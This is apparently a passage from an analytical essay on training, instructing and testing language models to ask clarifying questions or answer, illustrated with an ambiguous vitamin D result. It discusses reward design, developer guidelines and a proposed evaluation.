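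Another remedy is to train on complete and incomplete versions of the same question. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, did this with questions about images, such as whether the user may drive in the left lane, which depends on the country. One part of their system decides whether to ask a clarifying question, and another writes it. They collected 266 incomplete questions and wrote two variants of each, one that adds the missing fact and one that adds an irrelevant fact.

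For vitamin D, the variants might be "My vitamin D is 25 ng/mL, is that low?" and "My vitamin D was 25 on Tuesday, is that low?" The model should answer the first but treat the second as still incomplete, because it adds the day and not the unit. Without examples like the second, the model might learn only that longer questions need no clarification.

This training raised the largest of three models' accuracy on the decision from 59.5% to 70.2%, on a test set of about 80 questions. The model detected 83% of the incomplete questions, up from 38%. On ClearVQA, a different set of image questions, its accuracy was only 53.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs therefore seem to have helped mainly with questions similar to those used in training.

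A version that always asked a clarifying question got 20.5% of the final answers on ClearVQA right, compared with 34.5% for the version that could choose whether to ask. Needless clarifying questions may therefore reduce accuracy as well as waste time. But the gap is oddly large, since the precision and recall figures imply that the second version still asked for clarification on roughly 78% of the items.

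Cao and colleagues rewarded the part that writes questions for several things, including whether the user's reply changed the final answer. It gained 0.5 points if the answer changed and lost 0.3 if it didn't. This is a risky way to measure the quality of a question, because a change can make the answer worse and a useful question often leaves it unchanged. Suppose 30% of users have results in nmol/L, and a model would assume ng/mL unless it asked. Asking for the unit changes the answer only for that 30%, so this part of the reward averages 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.06. A misleading question that always turned a right answer into a wrong one would score 0.5. For this reason, the researchers used final accuracy as their main measure of success, but a developer could also include accuracy in the reward.

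These training methods treat asking and answering as the main choices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when there are only a few interpretations, it may be better to give several answers in one reply. Giving several answers is the best response to the vitamin D question under most assumptions in the earlier worked example. A model trained with these rewards would instead learn to ask for the unit and wait, unless the developer also included case-by-case answers among the candidates and scored them fairly.

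### What developers' written guidance says

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and gives each rule a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" as guidelines in the February 2025 version. OpenAI says users and developers can override guidelines.

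A user can therefore ask for an answer without caveats, as Meyer and colleagues did when they demanded only two limits and a unit. A model that complied would arguably be following the Spec. The Spec's rule against factual errors has more authority, but an interval that is right for some laboratories isn't clearly an error.

The October 2025 version from OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about "the user's intent and goals", and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The vitamin D question fits this awkwardly because the user's goal is obvious and the missing context is a fact about the test. The same passage treats a wrong medication dose as a mistake in carrying out the task, and its remedies for such mistakes include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. A model could follow the passage by asking for the unit, naming the unit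 it assumed, or saying that it isn't sure.

When a model works on its own, however, it should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Suppose a clinic's software sends thousands of results to a model overnight, and one says only "vitamin D 25". The model could assume the unit is ng/mL, or it could mark the result for a person to check. Marking it seems safer if the software will message the patient, but the principle doesn't specify how likely a guess has to be before the model may rely on it.

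OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer advice on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but no specific change to the advice on clarifying questions.

OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document. A grading model rates each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. There are fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the test provides little evidence about clarifying questions in particular. It also leaves out settings where the model works on its own.

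Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user really wants. On long tasks without a person present, it advises Claude to avoid stopping to wait where it reasonably can, for instance by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic's published system prompts for its late-2025 models (the standing instructions for its chat app) also tell Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for more information.

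Read literally, the constitution's advice on ambiguity might not cover the vitamin D question, which is underspecified rather than ambiguous. The system prompts more clearly support giving both cases and then asking for the unit. But a reply such as "25 is enough for most people. Which unit was it in?" also addresses the query before asking, and it would falsely reassure some users.

General documents like these can't list every blood test, but the developer of a health app can give a more specific instruction, such as "If a missing unit could change the verdict, give the verdict for each unit, then ask which one the report shows. Otherwise, just give the verdict." This tells the model how to answer the vitamin D question whether the result is 25 or 8.

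### A test of the whole behaviour

A developer who has trained or instructed a model this way needs to check that it asks when it should and answers when it can. A good test would use matched versions of each question, so that any difference in the replies comes from the missing fact. AmbigQA already has part of this structure. Each ambiguous question in Su and Cardie's sample comes with about four more specific rewrites. A test for blood results could add an irrelevant fact, as Cao and colleagues did, and a version in which the omission is harmless:

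| Version | Acceptable reply | Mistakes to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My vitamin D is 25, is that low?" | Both cases, a stated assumption or a question about the unit | A verdict that silently assumes a unit |
| "My vitamin D was 25 on Tuesday, is that low?" | The same | The same |
| "My vitamin D is 25 ng/mL, is that low?" | Enough for most people | A wrong verdict or a needless question |
| "My vitamin D is 25 nmol/L, is that low?" | Low | A wrong verdict or a needless question |
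| "My vitamin D is 8, is that low?" | Low | A wrong verdict or a needless question |

The test would report three figures:

- **Correct verdicts:** the share of conversations that end with the right verdict for that user
- **Needless questions:** the share of complete or harmless versions in which the model asks for a fact before giving a verdict
- **Unsupported defaults:** the share of incomplete versions in which the model gives one verdict without naming the fact it assumed

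Combining these measures into one score would hide important differences between models. A model that always asked for the unit would have no unsupported defaults, but it would ask needlessly whenever the result was already complete. One that silently assumed ng/mL whenever the unit was missing would never ask a needless question and would still get the last three versions right, so only its unsupported defaults would reveal the problem.

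The test has to continue after the first reply to show whether the conversation ends with the right verdict. Each incomplete version needs one simulated user whose result is in ng/mL, one whose result is in nmol/L and one who can't find the unit. For the third user, the model should give the verdict for each unit or advise on how to get the unit. The simulated users should know only what is on their report, so that they can't hint at the verdict. In a separate run, the prompt should state that nobody can reply, and a response that only asks a question would count as a failure.

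The prompts shouldn't mention missing facts or offer asking as an option, because both can make models ask more than they normally would. Each prompt should be run several times, since a model may ask for the unit in one reply and assume it in the next. Laboratory specialists should write the correct verdicts and check a sample of the automatic grading, especially for replies that state an assumption, which a grader could easily confuse with replies that make one silently.

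The test also needs enough different questions. If the true rate of unsupported defaults is 10%, testing 200 independent incomplete questions gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Repeating the same vitamin D question 200 times would give a precise rate for that question, but it would not show whether the model asks for the patient's sex when someone reports a testosterone of 20.
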